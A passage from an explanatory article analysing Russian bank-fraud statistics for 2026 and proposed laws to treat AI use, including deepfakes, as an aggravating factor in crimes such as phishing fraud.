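| Attempts that banks stopped | 17.5 million | 15.7 million | −10% |

The averages and the April–June sum are calculations from the published figures. They show more thefts of smaller amounts in the quarter when the unsubscribe warnings appeared. The changes are small, and many kinds of fraud could produce them, including the use of stolen card details.

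Almost all of the money came from individuals, who lost 6.56 billion roubles, up 0.6%, apparently from the previous quarter. Companies lost less than 700 million. Experts told Kommersant that fraudsters had concentrated on individuals because companies were better protected. The 0.6% rise is weak evidence for that, because it could also mean that fraudsters were just doing worse against companies.

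Kommersant's *Банки вернули жертвам мошенников более 520 млн рублей за III квартал* (2026) reports that banks returned just over 520 million roubles to victims in the third quarter, or 7.2% of the amount stolen. Banks also said they had prevented fraudulent operations worth 2.2 trillion roubles, about 300 times as much as fraudsters took. That comparison probably overstates how much money the banks saved. The prevented attempts averaged about 140,000 roubles, nine times the average successful theft, and repeated attempts on the same account may each add the full amount to the total.

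Kommersant's account doesn't break down the losses by route, such as email or phone, or by whether AI was used. Even a breakdown by route would be hard to interpret, because a fraud can begin with an email and end with a call. The bank sees the payment and perhaps hears about the call, but it may never learn about the form the victim filled in.

A large campaign could also go unnoticed in totals of this size. Suppose fraudsters sent ten million fake newsletters in one quarter, one in every thousand led to a completed form, and one in ten of the people who completed it lost the average amount. Then 10,000 people would have given away data, and 1,000 of them would have lost about 15 million roubles in total, or 0.2% of the quarter's losses. The Central Bank's figures therefore can't show whether such a campaign took place.

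Criminal cases are even rarer. According to Antipov, the Investigative Committee, a federal agency that handles serious crimes, investigated 36,600 cases involving information technology over three years, including 9,500 thefts. The police investigate most ordinary fraud, and a single case can have many victims, so these figures don't measure how common phishing is.

### Whether the law punishes the use of AI

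Russian criminal law can punish this fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Article 159 of the Criminal Code defines fraud as taking another person's property, or the right to it, by deception or abuse of trust. Article 272.1, which parliament added in 2024, covers illegally collecting, storing, using or transferring computer data that contain personal information. A fraudster who collects passport numbers through a fake form could therefore face charges before taking any money.

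Several officials wanted heavier sentences when criminals use AI. Argumenty i Fakty reported that in June 2026 the Investigative Committee called for a change to Article 63, which lists aggravating circumstances that let a judge choose a harsher sentence within the range for the crime. On 28 July, two days before the Shcherbachenko interview, Antipov said the committee's draft would make the use of information and communication technologies, including AI, an aggravating circumstance for any crime. The committee's head, Alexander Bastrykin, said courts should apply it where the technology was the main means of committing the crime or greatly increased the harm, giving cyberfraud as an example.

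Under that wording, the use of AI would make little legal difference in the July fraud. The fraud depends on email and websites, which are also communication technologies, so a court could treat a fraudster who wrote every word himself the same as one who used ChatGPT.

In July, deputies from the LDPR party and the senators Elena Afanasyeva and Vadim Dengin introduced a separate bill on deepfakes, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that it covers AI-made video, audio and images that imitate a real person's words or actions or show an invented person. The bill doesn't mention text, so a fake newsletter written entirely by AI would fall outside it, unless perhaps the newsletter included an AI-made photograph of a customer.

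The government and the Supreme Court responded cautiously. The government objected that other Russian laws don't yet regulate deepfakes, so courts might apply the term inconsistently. The Supreme Court pointed to the small number of criminal cases involving AI. It preferred to make the use of deepfakes an aggravating feature of particular crimes, such as fraud, which could give the aggravated offence its own range of sentences. Investigators may not look for AI when they can prove fraud without it, so the small number of cases doesn't show that criminals seldom use it.

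These proposals were still unsettled in the autumn. On 25 September, Parlamentskaya Gazeta quoted Senator Sheikin on whether to treat AI as an aggravating factor in slander. He said courts could consider AI when someone deliberately used it to increase the scale of a crime, but that lawmakers needed to define the conditions precisely. His test would fit a fraudster who used a language model to imitate a thousand small shops better than one who used it to correct the spelling in a single email. In either case, prosecutors would have to prove that the fraudster used AI, for example with records from a chatbot account.
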